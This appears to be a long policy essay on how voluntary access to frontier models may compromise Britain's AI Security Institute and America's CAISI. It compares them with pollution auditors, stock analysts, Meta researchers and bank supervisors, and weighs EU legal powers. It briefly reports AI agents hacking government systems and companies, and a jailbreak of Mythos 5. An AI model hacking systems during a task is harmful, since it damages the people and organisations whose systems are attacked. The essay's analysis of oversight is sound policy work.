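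Reynolds was rejecting a duty that would apply to every new frontier model. His position is compatible with the October clause if the clause instead gives ministers a power to use when they choose. But a lab that would keep its models out of Britain to avoid the duty might also dislike the power.

### Did testing cause the delay?

These answers show that ministers used AISI to defend the absence of a law, but not that Britain would have had a law without AISI. The timing suggests otherwise, because AISI was already operating when Labour promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto. Critics could reply that testing was a poor excuse in 2024, when labs often failed to supply their models, and became a better one as access improved. That may explain why ministers cited AISI so much in 2026, but not why the promised consultation had already failed to appear.

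American policy changed in early 2025, and Britain's changed with it. Rachovitsa argues in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that Britain moved away from AI safety to align itself with new American priorities. Both countries refused to sign the statement at that year's Paris summit and later dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. American influence could explain these choices, but Britain could also have made them without pressure. At a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing in February 2026, Lord Rook mentioned rumours that Britain's eagerness for a technology deal with the US was weakening its ties to other countries. Narayan called the US a key ally and listed other governments he had met, which neither confirms nor refutes the rumours.

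Growth policy is another likely cause of the delay. When a Liberal Democrat asked in May where the government's AI bill was, Narayan replied that the government had delivered 75% of its plan for AI opportunities and that IT and AI had helped to revive productivity. He did not cite AISI. The question had also been about the economy, so the answer was not a complete evasion, but it suggests that the government cared most about growth.

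Ministers value AISI's access to models partly for economic and diplomatic reasons, so testing is hard to separate from growth and American pressure. Cavanaugh and Singer say this privileged access helps both growth and national security, and that an assurance industry employing more than 12,500 people has grown up around AISI. A government that believes this would hesitate to pass a law that might endanger the access, even if it thought testing had done little to make AI safer.

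In February Narayan presented testing as part of a system that already dealt with the risks, but by December Reynolds and the officials were arguing from fear of what Britain would lose by legislating. When a lab withholds a model, Narayan's argument becomes weaker but the later one becomes stronger, because ministers see again that labs and the White House can withdraw access. A government that accepts the later argument could put off a law for as long as it values that access.

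The government proposed its clause on inspecting and testing AI companies only weeks after AISI lost access to new models. This timing supports the critics, because it is what one would expect if reliable access had been delaying a law. But two other developments could each have prompted the clause on their own. AI agents had attacked government computer systems in several countries that autumn, and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had drawn attention to the risks.

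Even without AISI, Labour would probably have delayed the bill, because it would still have wanted growth, American goodwill and the latest models. But ministers would have had more trouble explaining to Parliament what they were doing instead. By late 2026, testing seems to have given the government another reason to continue the delay.

### The government as partner and examiner

The British government has also signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models AISI tests. In March 2026 an MP asked whether these agreements contained specific, measurable deliverables. Narayan gave no measures, but said that Anthropic was developing an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and that OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice. He also cited AISI's collaboration with the companies, which had led OpenAI and Anthropic to address dozens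 of vulnerabilities before release.

A minister thus cited testing as one of the benefits when asked what the partnerships had achieved. The science department gave a similar answer when *The Guardian* investigated its agreement with OpenAI. According to Claw Times, the department admitted that it had run no trials under the agreement in eight months, but said it was pleased with progress and pointed to AISI's work on testing and safeguards. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that such partnerships escape the usual rules for government purchasing, and that the OpenAI memorandum doesn't explain how anyone will measure progress.

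This creates a conflict of interest for ministers even if AISI's staff have none. Suppose AISI discovers that Claude is easy to manipulate just before the government puts an assistant built by Anthropic on its website. Ministers would want to know because citizens would be using the assistant, but they might not want the public to know because they had announced the project and the finding would embarrass them. AISI's staff would then have to publish a report that was awkward for both the lab and their own superiors.

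The science department was responsible for both AISI and the OpenAI partnership until Burnham's reorganisation, which did not fully separate the roles. In a House of Commons letter in September, Onwurah addressed Narayan as a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, so the minister who speaks for AISI also has a post in the department responsible for industry.

Commercial ties could also help AISI. A lab that wants government contracts has a reason to submit its models, and ministers could require testing before the government buys a model. But there is no public sign that the government used this leverage when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. A government that has promised to improve public services with a lab's products may find it hard to threaten that lab.

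### After Mythos Preview

AISI's results seem to have increased demand for binding rules in the months after April 2026, at least among politicians and campaigners. If testing mainly reassured people, demand should have fallen. That April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and AISI published its own evaluation of the model. *After Mythos*, by the American advocacy group ARI, concluded that voluntary oversight was no longer enough. ARI wanted independent pre-release checks and safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It acknowledged that Anthropic had acted responsibly but saw little that would make the next developer do the same.

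Ritchie used the same events to argue for a British regulator. Anthropic's executives had decided which companies would get Mythos to strengthen their defences, while the British government had no formal say, even though AISI had examined the model. Ritchie compared AISI to an excellent fire alarm in a building without sprinklers, rejecting the idea that it already provides the protection a law would.

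AISI's findings also gave critics evidence for binding rules. The peer who told the Lords in June about the flaws in Fable 5 and Mythos was demanding a statutory power to delay dangerous launches. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work invaluable but still recommended a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Campaigners would have found it harder to argue for such laws if the only evidence of danger had come from the labs.

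AISI can't take all the credit, because Anthropic had announced that Mythos was dangerous, and ARI relied heavily on the company's account of the flaws Mythos had found. The polls Ritchie cites also don't show that the public changed its mind. In early 2025, 78% of the British public thought the government should regulate AI. In December 2025, 89% wanted an independent regulator, and in 2026, 85% wanted stronger laws. We can't infer a trend from these polls because they asked different questions, but support was already very high before the public had heard of Mythos.

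Despite greater demand for testing, neither the United States nor Britain yet requires labs to submit their models. An American executive order in June set up a testing framework, but participation was still voluntary. Reynolds rejected a British requirement a few days after the head of MI6 called for testing before release to become the norm.

Growing calls for regulation may also put AISI in a difficult position, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path. If AISI publishes an alarming finding, campaigners can use it to demand a regulator, and officials fear that AISI would lose its access if there were one. AISI therefore has a reason to soften its findings even when the lab concerned would not have objected to them. It has not always done so, since it published the letter to Burnham and its criticism of Mythos 5 during that debate.

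## What other inspected industries show about access by consent

AISI and CAISI are only three years old and publish too few findings for outsiders to tell how much they have held back for fear of losing access. Other examiners have depended for longer on the companies they examine, and researchers have measured some of the effects. Pollution auditors in India relied on factories for their fees. Financial analysts rely on company managers for information, and a group of American academics relied on Meta for data. Bank supervisors in New York had full legal powers but still deferred to the banks.

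Researchers mostly chose these cases because somebody already suspected a problem, so the cases provide little evidence of how often dependence corrupts an examiner. They are more useful for understanding how it happens and what reduces it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to have outside auditors measure their emissions every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who sends the report to the factory and the state's pollution board. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, may not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for false reports. But auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about four times as much, so auditors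 who charged that little probably skipped some of the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial, run with the pollution board in 2009 and 2010, of 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half the factories kept the old system as a control group. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, almost twice what the control factories said they paid. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'.

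Near the end of the trial, engineers also rechecked some of the control factories and found that the old system was unreliable. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors put 73% of their readings just under the limit, a range where only 19% of the engineers' readings fell. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings were false reports of compliance.

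The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked for both groups of factories at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories that had not hired them. The same firms therefore became more honest when the factory no longer chose and paid them and someone might check their work, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

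The factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings usually vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern to the penalties, because the board punished extreme polluters most severely. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten. Accurate reports probably changed what factories did because the board could act on them. AISI can write an equally accurate report about an unreleased model, but no British agency has the power to stop the model's release.

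The researchers made the changes together, so the trial cannot show which one mattered most. They argue that the changes depended on one another. A randomly assigned auditor might still take a bribe if nobody rechecked the readings, and an auditor the factory had chosen would still profit from a reputation for leniency. There is weaker evidence about the bonus for accuracy. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the control group.

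Labs do not pay AISI or CAISI, so neither has the main conflict of interest that Gujarat's factory auditors had. But a lab can refuse to let any government test its model, whereas a factory in Gujarat was legally required to have an audit and could choose only who did it. Even with that requirement, about three in ten factories filed no report in a given year, some because they disputed that it applied to them.

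Random assignment would achieve little with so few government testers, but rechecking could work well for AI because a second tester can put the same questions to the same version of a model, provided the lab still makes it available. A chimney is harder to recheck because its emissions change from day to day. Suppose a second tester re-examined a random fifth of the models AISI had tested and found every flaw AISI had found in them. If AISI had kept quiet about serious flaws in five models, the chance that the second tester would examine at least one of them would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. That would deter an institute that cared about its reputation, as long as the second tester did not fear the same labs.

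### Analysts who need managers to talk to them

Financial analysts have a conflict closer to AISI's. They forecast companies' profits and advise investors whether to buy the shares. The companies don't pay them for this, but managers know things that would improve the forecasts and can choose whom to talk to. If an analyst tells investors to sell, the finance director may stop returning her calls.

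Analysts used to recommend buying too often and to forecast profits that were too high. In *Conflicts of Interest and Analysts Behavior*, Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010) name the wish for privileged information as one cause of this bias that American regulators took seriously. They cite Terence Lim (2001), who argued that even an analyst who cares only about accuracy can have good reason to flatter managers. Suppose that without managers' help her forecasts are typically wrong by 10 cents a share. With their help, the error falls to 4 cents, but she must add 2 cents of optimism to stay on good terms. Even if the two errors always add together, her forecasts are off by only 6 cents, and her clients are better off.

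Defenders of voluntary testing similarly argue that a tester with access can do more good than a blunter one without it. But while investors who know that analysts add about 2 cents can subtract them, readers of an AISI report cannot correct for an omitted flaw, because they do not know whether there was one or what kind it was.

The bias also depends on what managers want at the time. Months before a company announces its results, managers usually like high forecasts, which support the share price. Just before the announcement, they prefer forecasts low enough to beat, and analysts tend to adjust their forecasts accordingly. A lab may similarly welcome an alarming report on its model's hacking ability but resent a dull one on its safeguards, so a tester could sound fearless while avoiding the subject the lab cares about most.

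Managers' private conversations with analysts leave no public record, so researchers have had to look for indirect signs that critics lose access. Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, reasoned that analysts who received more help from managers should become more accurate. They compared analysts' forecasts before and after each recommendation and found that accuracy relative to other analysts improved more after favourable recommendations than after unfavourable ones. They used about 20,000 recommendations from 1993 to 2002, according to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006).

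Analysts' gain in accuracy about companies they had recommended was largest before 2000, when America's Securities and Exchange Commission introduced Regulation Fair Disclosure. The rule stops listed companies from giving important information to favoured analysts before everyone else. It should have made managers' private help less valuable without changing how hard analysts worked. The timing therefore supports the view that managers had been rewarding favourable analysts with information, rather than the view that analysts became more accurate because they worked harder on those companies.

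Access to managers was still valuable after the rule. Managers still choose who may question them on conference calls about their results. Transcripts from after 2000 show that analysts with favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question, and that analysts who downgraded a company tended to lose some of this access. Green, Jame and colleagues (2014) studied conferences at which brokers introduce managers to investors. If an analyst's firm had hosted a company, the company's share price moved more when she changed her recommendation, especially in the days after the conference. Analysts at these firms also made more accurate and timely forecasts than analysts at firms that had not hosted the company.

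Hovakimian and Saenyasiri found that a 2003 settlement reduced bias in analysts' profit forecasts more than the disclosure rule had. Under the settlement, American regulators made large investment banks separate their analysts from the bankers who sold services to the companies those analysts covered. The average bias then fell significantly, and the median bias almost disappeared. The settlement may not have caused all of the improvement, because it followed the collapse of technology shares and several scandals, and forecasts improved similarly for all analysts even though only some banks had signed.

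If the settlement did cause much of the improvement, an employer's other business with a company can distort reports more than the need for access does. AISI's employer has other business with the labs, such as the assistant that Anthropic is developing for the government's website. Critics who look only at the labs' control of access may therefore overlook the larger conflict of interest.

Analysts' mistakes are also much easier to discover than AISI's omissions. A company publishes its actual profits within months, so investors can see which analysts were wrong and in which direction. A dozen or more analysts cover many large companies, and one who is out of favour with a company can still publish. If AISI leaves a flaw out of a report, the public may learn of it only after someone has exploited it.

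### Academics who studied an election with Meta

In 2020 Meta let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American presidential election. Two of them, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the project and chose 15 others, who worked with dozens of Meta employees. In some experiments, users stopped using the platforms for a time or saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of the order chosen by Facebook's algorithm. The first four papers appeared in July 2023. The experiments changed what people saw and how much they used the platforms, but not their political attitudes.

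The academics accepted no pay from Meta, although Meta paid for the study. They registered their plans before seeing results, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta could not block a result merely because it disliked it. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence".

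The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He sat through more than 500 hours of meetings, read drafts and emails, and interviewed people on both sides. In his *Science* report, "Independence by permission", he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but said it should not be a model for future work with companies. He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

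The academics never had raw data on individual users. They could have got it by becoming temporary employees of Meta, but refused in order to stay independent. Instead, they checked the code and watched over a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran analyses. METR's team at Anthropic has made nearly the opposite choice, accepting something close to an employee's access along with restrictions on what it may publish.

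Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. The academics asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics regretted not having the data, and a Meta researcher replied that such an analysis had been possible. Another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had been evasive or the two sides had misunderstood each other. AISI's researchers could easily have the same trouble with a lab, because they may not know what to ask for.

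Meta also influenced which papers came first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments on users' feeds, which they told Wagner they expected to find the smallest effects. Newspapers then reported that Facebook might not be to blame for political polarisation. There was an innocent reason for the order, since these papers were the easiest to finish and the most likely to get into a leading journal. Wagner accepted that the academics had agreed to it, but he thought Meta had guided it. He also wrote that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that affected the academics' independence, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

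The academics do not seem to have published a formal reply to Wagner, but several defended the project. Tucker told Times Higher Education that the findings showed the value of giving outside researchers platforms' data (*Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, 2023). According to the Columbia Journalism Review, several of the researchers, and Wagner himself, said that Meta had supplied virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. This is compatible with Wagner's criticism, because a company that answers nearly every request can still benefit when researchers don't know what else to ask for.

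The argument was still going on two years later. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, agreed with critics that companies should not have so much power over data, but denied that Meta had controlled how the researchers coded their variables. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* objected that academics had relied on Meta's own systems for classifying content. It also pointed out that Meta had used "break glass" measures, emergency changes to its algorithm meant to reduce polarisation, while the researchers were collecting data. The original papers did not explicitly mention this.

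This is probably the most serious criticism of the findings. If Meta had already made everyone's feed less divisive, comparing altered feeds with ordinary ones might have understated the effect of Facebook's usual algorithm. The academics could have reported every result honestly and still misled readers. AISI faces a similar risk whenever a lab changes a model or its safeguards between testing and launch.

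Meta used the researchers' credibility to its advantage. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, counted 18 uses of the word "independent" in the company's press release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that the papers added to evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to this interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Clegg had wanted to release his statement before the papers. Stroud and Tucker got him to wait, but they could not stop Meta from presenting its own version. Critics of voluntary testing fear that labs will use AISI's reputation in the same way.

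Other researchers can recheck part of the work because the University of Michigan holds the project's data, according to ICPSR's *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available* (2023). Repeating the experiments would usually require a platform's cooperation, which CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) describes as rare. That commentary discusses a newer experiment that reordered people's feeds without the platform's help and changed how they felt about the opposing party. The experiment tested a different change to the feed in a different period, so it does not refute the Meta papers. It shows that researchers can answer some important questions without a company's permission, as AISI has done by testing models already on sale.

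Companies may often influence which questions social media researchers study. Almost a third of the studies one group of researchers examined had undisclosed ties to industry, according to UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). Studies with such ties were more likely to concentrate on particular topics. The companies may have steered researchers towards those topics, or researchers already interested in those topics may have been keener to work with the companies.

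The Meta academics had less future access to protect than AISI does, because most of what they needed from the company was for a single project. The limits Wagner described came mainly from what Meta chose to show and allow, and AISI would face similar limits even if it did not fear losing access to the next model.

### Supervisors at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of America's largest banks. Its examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, and many used to work full-time in the banks' offices. A bank cannot send them away because it dislikes a report. If inspectors softened their findings only because they lacked power, these examiners would have had no reason to do so.

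In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out what had gone wrong. He interviewed its staff and wrote a confidential report that later became public. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) quotes his finding that many people thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference" to the banks. This had made them less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

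Beim's report helps explain why legal powers had not made the examiners bolder. The examiners depended on the bankers' goodwill and often thought that avoiding confrontation would make their work easier, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. Even when examiners can demand a document, they rely on bankers to explain it patiently. AI testers would rely on a lab's engineers in the same way, even if a law gave them access. Kwak's theory that regulators adopt bankers' outlook also fits the report, especially since many examiners saw more of the banks' employees than of their own colleagues.

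Senior officers asked Beim to take the quotation about capture out of the report, a small example of pressure to soften criticism. He refused. By his account, they gave no argument and were only embarrassed. Beim had little to lose because he was an outsider with a job elsewhere, but an examiner who hoped for promotion might have removed the quotation.

The New York Fed tried to change, but the problem may have persisted. Carmen Segarra, an examiner it hired in 2011 and dismissed after seven months, secretly recorded her meetings. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about Goldman Sachs, the bank she examined. The New York Fed denied that this was why it had dismissed her. Bloomberg News reports that during Donald Trump's first presidency, officials abandoned a plan to address the closeness between banks and the examiners who work inside them.

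This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Beim had no control group, and he collected opinions from staff who already knew how the crisis had ended. He could not measure how many dangerous loans a tougher examiner would have stopped. Still, one captured body with full legal powers is enough to refute the idea that statutory access prevents capture, and several New York Fed employees thought they worked for one.

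Statutory access could still help. AISI was shut out for several weeks, which the banks never did to the New York Fed's examiners. The New York Fed could also replace an overly deferential examiner with someone tougher and keep its access, whereas a lab might stop submitting its models if AISI did the same.

### How AISI and CAISI compare

The four groups of examiners differ in who chooses and pays them, whether the company can end their access, whether anyone rechecks their results, and who decides what the public sees.

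| Examiner | Who chooses and pays it | Can the company end access? | Does anyone recheck? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old system | The factory | It can switch auditors | Rarely | Auditors report to the factory and regulator |
| Gujarat auditors, in the trial | Chance, and a central fund | No | Yes, a fifth of readings | Auditors report to the factory and regulator |
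| Financial analysts | Their bank or broker | Managers can stop talking | Yes, when results come out | Their bank or broker |
| Academics with Meta | The two lead academics chose; Meta paid the study's costs | Yes | Partly, from archived data | The academics, within privacy and legal limits |
| New York Fed supervisors | The New York Fed | No | Rarely from outside | The Fed, which keeps most findings confidential |

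The table below compares the two government testers with these examiners. Each arrangement gets a rough score of 2 if it protects the tester's independence well, 1 if it gives some protection, and 0 if it gives little.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and pay | 2: the government hires and taxpayers pay | 2: the government hires and taxpayers pay |
| Security of access | 0: the labs can end it, and so can Washington | 1: labs may refuse, but their own government can press them |
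| Rechecking | 1: some joint tests, and one incident that Anthropic also examined | 0: few joint tests, and most findings are unavailable to outsiders |
| Publication | 1: it publishes criticism, under terms nobody outside can read | 0: it has published almost nothing about American models |

Some of these scores are debatable. A sceptic could give both testers only 1 for choice and pay, because a lab that can't choose AISI's staff can still choose to work with a different tester. CAISI's 1 for access depends on political pressure, not a legal right, so it could change with the administration. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because AISI's 2 for pay does not make up for its 0 for access. A publicly funded tester can still lose access to the model it wants to test.

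Public funding removes the conflict of interest that caused most of the damage in Gujarat. AISI earns nothing extra when a lab likes its report, and no rival can take its budget by offering a gentler test. But analysts are not paid by the companies they follow either, and evidence suggests that many still skewed their forecasts so that managers would keep talking to them. AISI is in a similar position with the labs. Its frank reports in 2026 show that it can resist the pressure, as some analysts presumably did.

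CAISI has more in common with the New York Fed. A lab would be reluctant to refuse the American government, so CAISI is less likely than AISI to lose access over a harsh report. Yet outsiders see very little of what either CAISI or the New York Fed's supervisors have found. The New York Fed's deference became known because it commissioned an outsider to interview its staff and his report became public. Nobody has published a similar review of CAISI.

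## Whether legal powers or other safeguards would end the dependence

A lab can influence a government tester by withholding its next model, limiting what the tester publishes, hiring the tester's staff, or using the tester's reputation to reassure the public. Most proposed remedies address only one or two of these problems, and some make another worse.

### The European Union's right to test

Giving testers a legal right of access is the most obvious remedy, and the European Union already has a version of it. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and order corrections. A lab that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

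The AI Office has only a limited power to test models. Under the text published as the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It can then test a model to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, or to check whether a lab is obeying the Act when the lab's documents don't settle this. AISI asks labs to submit every new model before launch, but Article 92 doesn't require this. The office may still be able to test models before release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases.

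Once the AI Office has grounds for a test, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand source code, everything a lab's own employees can use, and the model's weights, which are the numbers needed to run a copy. The Commission can set a minimum speed so that the lab can't provide a connection too slow for testing. It can also make the lab switch off any logs that would show what the testers are doing. In an emergency, if a lab appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

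These rules would prevent several of the small penalties a lab can impose on AISI, but they cannot make an engineer explain the system well.

As far as the public record shows, the AI Office had not ordered a lab to hand over a model by early December 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies, though lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

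In November the Commission asked both labs for more details, including the number of incidents and what the labs had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter urging the EU to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. The signatories, including campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament, objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what labs declare about themselves.

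Four months is not long, and the Act directs the office to start with documents when it checks compliance. But Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the first requests left out some developers because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. That may have been a sensible way to save time, but it could also be an early case of the deference that David Beim found among New York Fed examiners, who had all the legal powers they needed.

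The AI Office is also understaffed. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, while AISI, which can't compel anyone, has more than 100 technical staff. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, has recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Until then the AI Office may have to rely on outside experts, and the rules partly address their ties to labs. The Commission must consider whether an expert has shared owners, managers or staff with a lab, or has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. An engineer who left OpenAI 13 months earlier might still qualify. The same rules bind experts to confidentiality and give them no right to publish, so European law secures access much better than publication.

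Even a tester with full access can accept too much of what a lab tells it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that labs still partly define what "safe" means and decide when they have tested enough. She proposes a public list of such choices, which would make labs disclose each decision without telling them how to decide. This would be cheap and, unlike a right of entry, would address the outlook that testers and labs may share.

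### Why the EU's cybersecurity agency waited

ENISA's long wait for Anthropic's Mythos 5 is weak evidence of how quickly a lab would obey a legal order, because nobody issued one. At the start of June, Anthropic was preparing to give the agency access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). That month, an ENISA source said the two sides still had to agree on terms and a secure way to use the model, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Then the US government barred foreigners from using the model.

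The EU cybersecurity agency began testing in September under a voluntary arrangement. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission had said it would seek access if necessary but has not said whether this pressure produced the agreement. The AI Office's own powers took effect only in August.

A legal order would have shortened the negotiation, but the model would still have to be kept secure, which matters more as access deepens. Hurel and colleagues describe what could go wrong with six types of access, ranging from sending a model questions to reaching its computing infrastructure. They recommend ordinary security principles, such as giving testers only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. An office that demanded a model's weights would have to guard them as well as the lab does, which would cost money and require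 specialists it may not have.

### What a British law could require

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation can give AISI the power to compel labs. A British law could copy the EU's rules on depth of access. It could also require, as the EU's rules do not, that labs submit each new frontier model a fixed number of weeks before its British launch and name engineers who will answer the testers' questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute would go further and let a regulator block the release.

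The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, fears that labs would respond by keeping their best models out of Britain. An invented example shows when that would be rational. A lab has a worldwide turnover of £50 billion a year and makes £500 million in profit from British customers. A fine of 3% of turnover would be £1.5 billion, but the lab could leave Britain and lose only the £500 million. It would therefore submit its models as long as doing so cost less than £500 million a year.

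Two weeks of testing would cost a lab far less than leaving the country. A lab would leave only if it feared something much more expensive, such as a long launch delay, the theft of its model, or dozens of other countries demanding the same. A law that limited the length of the test and set strict security rules would give labs less reason to leave. Reynolds's argument is therefore weaker against a duty to submit models for testing than against a power to block their release.

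His fear is more plausible if Washington objects. If the US government ordered an American lab not to share a model with foreigners and Britain ordered it to share the model with AISI, the lab would almost certainly obey the US government. No British statute would have preserved AISI's access in September 2026 if the White House had turned its request into an order.

Britain would also have to decide who holds the power to demand access. The AI Office has that power, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence research institute RUSI, says labs are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. Parliament could keep AISI as a scientific body that requests access, and let a separate regulator order a lab to provide it if the lab refuses. AISI would then keep some of the trust that its defenders value, and a lab would gain little by refusing. Britain would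 need a new regulator, or new staff at an existing one.

### Pressure without a statute

The US government has shown that it can get labs to do what it wants without a testing law. On 2 June 2026 an executive order asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before release. The White House reportedly shortened the testing period from 90 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A classified threshold decides which models the order covers, so outsiders can't check whether officials apply it evenly.

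Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

According to a letter from five senators, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), the department and the company then negotiated out of public view for 18 days. Selected partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the controls ended on 30 June. The government at first gave no specific reason, and later described the problem as a narrow jailbreak. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

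In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for sharing information about software vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners who get their most capable models first. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web concluded that the government had nevertheless gained authority over who gets frontier AI, without legislation or a regulator.

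The executive order alone does not amount to licensing, since a lab may ignore it. But a lab that has seen the government disable a rival's two best models has good reason to treat a request as a condition of release. In effect, that resembles a licence without the usual protections, which let companies read the criteria, submit evidence and appeal. The five senators had to ask the administration whether any such process existed. They wanted Congress to pass a public framework, and warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models.

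This pressure mostly replaces CAISI's dependence on the labs with direction by the White House. A lab is now unlikely to deny CAISI a model because of a harsh report. But the officials who can make a lab cooperate can also tell CAISI what to test and what to keep secret.

American pressure means that Washington, as well as the labs, can cut off AISI's access. Chatham House objects that restricting allied safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. RUSI warns that, without common standards, each lab must negotiate on its own with Washington and may let the government shape what the lab offers, partly because being a trusted partner is commercially valuable.

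Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied campaign groups want a statute for a different reason. In a September letter to the Senate, they argued that companies decide how open to be when openness is voluntary, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. If Congress wrote the criteria into law and required public reports, CAISI could keep most of its present leverage over labs while the White House lost some of its control over CAISI. The administration would have to accept limits on powers it already uses freely.

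### A right to publish

Neither European law nor American pressure gives testers a secure right to tell the public what they found. Few people have proposed detailed rules on what a government tester may publish. The best starting point is a November 2026 paper about private evaluators, in which Kalkar and colleagues propose different reports for different readers. The lab and an oversight body would get everything, while the public would get a formal statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limitations.

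A government could adapt this into a fixed right to publish. The access agreement would give a lab perhaps two weeks to comment on a draft and let it ask for a delay while it fixed a flaw. The tester would then have to publish the report and mark any passage it had removed. Because the agreement would require a report on every model, a lab could no longer treat publication as a hostile act by the tester. Members of the tester's staff who hoped to work at the lab would also have less opportunity to argue against publishing.

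The deadline would have to be short. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading lab's releases, so a report published 90 days after launch would often describe a model the lab had already replaced. AISI's warning about GPT-6 Astra took 25 days, about 40% of that average.

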